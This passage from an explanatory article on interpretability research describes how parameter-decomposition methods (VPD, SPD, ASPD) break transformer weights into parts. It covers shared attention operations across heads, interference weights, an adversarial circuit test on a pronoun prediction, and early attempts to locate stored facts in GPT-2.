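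For attention, Bushnaq and colleagues focused on layer 1, which has six heads of 128 dimensions each. They found 15 query parts, 48 key parts, 226 value parts and 97 output parts in use. Every query and key part spanned more than one head, and most had some weight in all six.

The researchers call this weak evidence of shared computation, because a part may have a little weight in a head without doing anything useful there. They therefore split each head's attention scores into contributions from pairs of parts. Leaving out scaling, the score of head $h$ for reading position $j$ from position $i$ is

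$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{c} (v_a \cdot x_i)\,(u^h_a \cdot u^h_c)\,(v_c \cdot x_j)$$

where $a$ runs over query parts, $c$ runs over key parts, and $u^h$ is the slice of a part that belongs to head $h$. Suppose a query part reads 2 at "is" and a key part reads 3 at "it". If their slices have a dot product of 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 0.6 to the second's. In this model the middle factor also depends on the distance between the two words.

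One pair of parts makes heads attend to the previous token and other recent tokens. Both parts are needed on more than 96% of tokens. The pair is strongest in L1H1, which places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but it also affects other heads. Ablating the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query part had no visible effect.

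The heads appear to move different information with this shared attention pattern. The researchers compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read, weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. For most heads, these directions overlapped no more than those of random matrices would, and the directions the heads wrote to overlapped only slightly more. The low overlap makes simple redundancy less likely, and together the heads may copy more information from the previous token than one head could carry. However, ablating the query part removes it from all the heads at once, so this test cannot show whether each head's share would work by itself.

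The same query part also pairs with a key part for punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. This pair directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text, over a short distance in some heads and a long one in L1H4. L1H1 therefore takes part in at least two operations, each involving several heads.

A more specialised query part responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar linking verbs, such as "seems", but it usually matters only when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there". One key part marks "it", and another marks mainly "there", "here" and some uses of "it". Together, the query and key parts help the model detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems", though a verb sometimes attends by mistake to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Their effect is much less spread out across heads than that of the previous-token pair, with most of it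 in L1H3, some in L1H5 and almost none elsewhere.

These examples show operations that cross heads and heads that take part in several operations, which are two ingredients of attention head superposition. They do not show a shortage of dimensions, because all 48 key parts could fit at right angles to one another within a single head's 128 dimensions, and the 226 value parts could do so within the layer's 768. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the term "attention head superposition" only for layers whose computations share heads and outnumber them, and warns that this may not happen in general.

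### Connections that exist only because features share space

A weight can be large without being part of any operation the model performs. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe connections that arise only because features overlap. They call the note preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows the problem. The network only has to copy each feature to itself, so the ideal weights between features would be 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying out the actual weights gives

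$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The six connections in this table that make each feature appear to suppress the other two are side effects of the lack of space. They affect the output when features coincide, but they don't help the network do its task.

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a larger toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated model, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would also have removed useful ones. A more reliable test is to remove each connection and see whether the loss rises, but a model with millions of features has far too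 many connections to test this way.

Tables of a head's weights can contain the same kind of noise. Some word pairs in GPT-2 XL's knowledge hubs may be strong only because the embeddings of different words overlap. In layer 1 of the VPD model, 15 query parts and 48 key parts form 720 pairs in each head, and a pair can look strong in the weights even if its two parts are rarely active on the same text. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also measure how much a pair contributes to the scores on actual prompts.

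Olah and colleagues raise a deeper problem for parameter decomposition, that the weights of overlapping circuits may not add up. For example, two features might share one dimension, with one stored as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. If the model has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, but if each feature had its own part with a weight of 2, the parts would add up to 4. One could call the shared weight a single part, but that seems less natural in the more complicated cases the note describes, where features only partly share weights.

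### Six parts or 150

On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the VPD model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts behind this prediction. They needed six parts to preserve it with everything else removed, and those six gave "her" a probability of 0.895. They needed 150 when they also trained against an adversary.

The six parts look like a complete explanation but fail an adversarial test. Some carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through attention in layer 3, and the others detect that a word such as "her" could follow the verb. They also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But when an adversary chose the strengths of the other parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Using random masks in the search produced a set of 14 parts that failed just as badly. With the 150 parts, the adversary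 could reduce the probability only to 0.443.

The researchers conclude that the six parts are enough to produce the answer but leave out most of the computation, including whatever suppresses other answers. They suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw. The number 150 may be too high, though. The search used a single prompt, so the adversary did not have to find masks that were harmful on many texts, and some of the parts may be included only to counter noise.

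Attention does not select the gender in this example. The query and key parts in layer 3 are active on almost every token and are part of general previous-token behaviour, so the female attribute would move to the next word whether or not a pronoun was likely. Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads also write facts that are not needed to complete the prompt. But gender is part of the meaning of "princess", and predicting "her" is much simpler than recalling where the Colosseum is.

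### Larger models and actual facts

The first tests of VPD on larger models are discouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. For each part, they gave a language model four texts that activated the part and one that activated another part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

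| Correct choices | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Removing VPD's parts from the weights was also no more selective than removing random ones. These results come from a competing team, and only the Qwen matrix belonged to an attention layer. ASPD also has an easier task in one respect, because it ties each part to a feature of the activations and does not require that the unneeded parts be removable in any combination. A part can therefore be easy to label without passing the test that VPD was designed for.

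Cao and colleagues also used ASPD to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, and traced the name-completion circuit through the resulting parts. Removing one query part and one key part from L8H6 largely suppressed its attention pattern in the circuit. This shows that researchers can isolate one function within a known head, but not that any function depends on several heads together.

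Facts have received much less attention. Bushnaq and colleagues chose pronouns, brackets and emoticons for their case studies. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, had earlier applied SPD to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". (The VPD paper describes this as work on a single layer, but their training procedure swaps in varying subsets of the decomposed layers, which implies that there were several.)

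They found 96 active parts. In the MLP of layer 0, two parts were active only on pieces of Kobe Bryant's name and one was active only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these parts in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport, but had little effect on 100 other facts. For Bryant, the effect was largest when they suppressed the directions for both his first and last names.

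Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stores the two facts, much earlier than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues identified. But the parts might instead help the model recognise the names. Without them, later layers could fail to retrieve the sport even if they stored it. With the part for Woods suppressed, the model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete, but that prompt does not require it to read his name, so the result fits either explanation. A better test would suppress the part and ask for other facts about Woods, such as his nationality. If the model lost those answers too, the part would be more likely to identify him than to store his sport.
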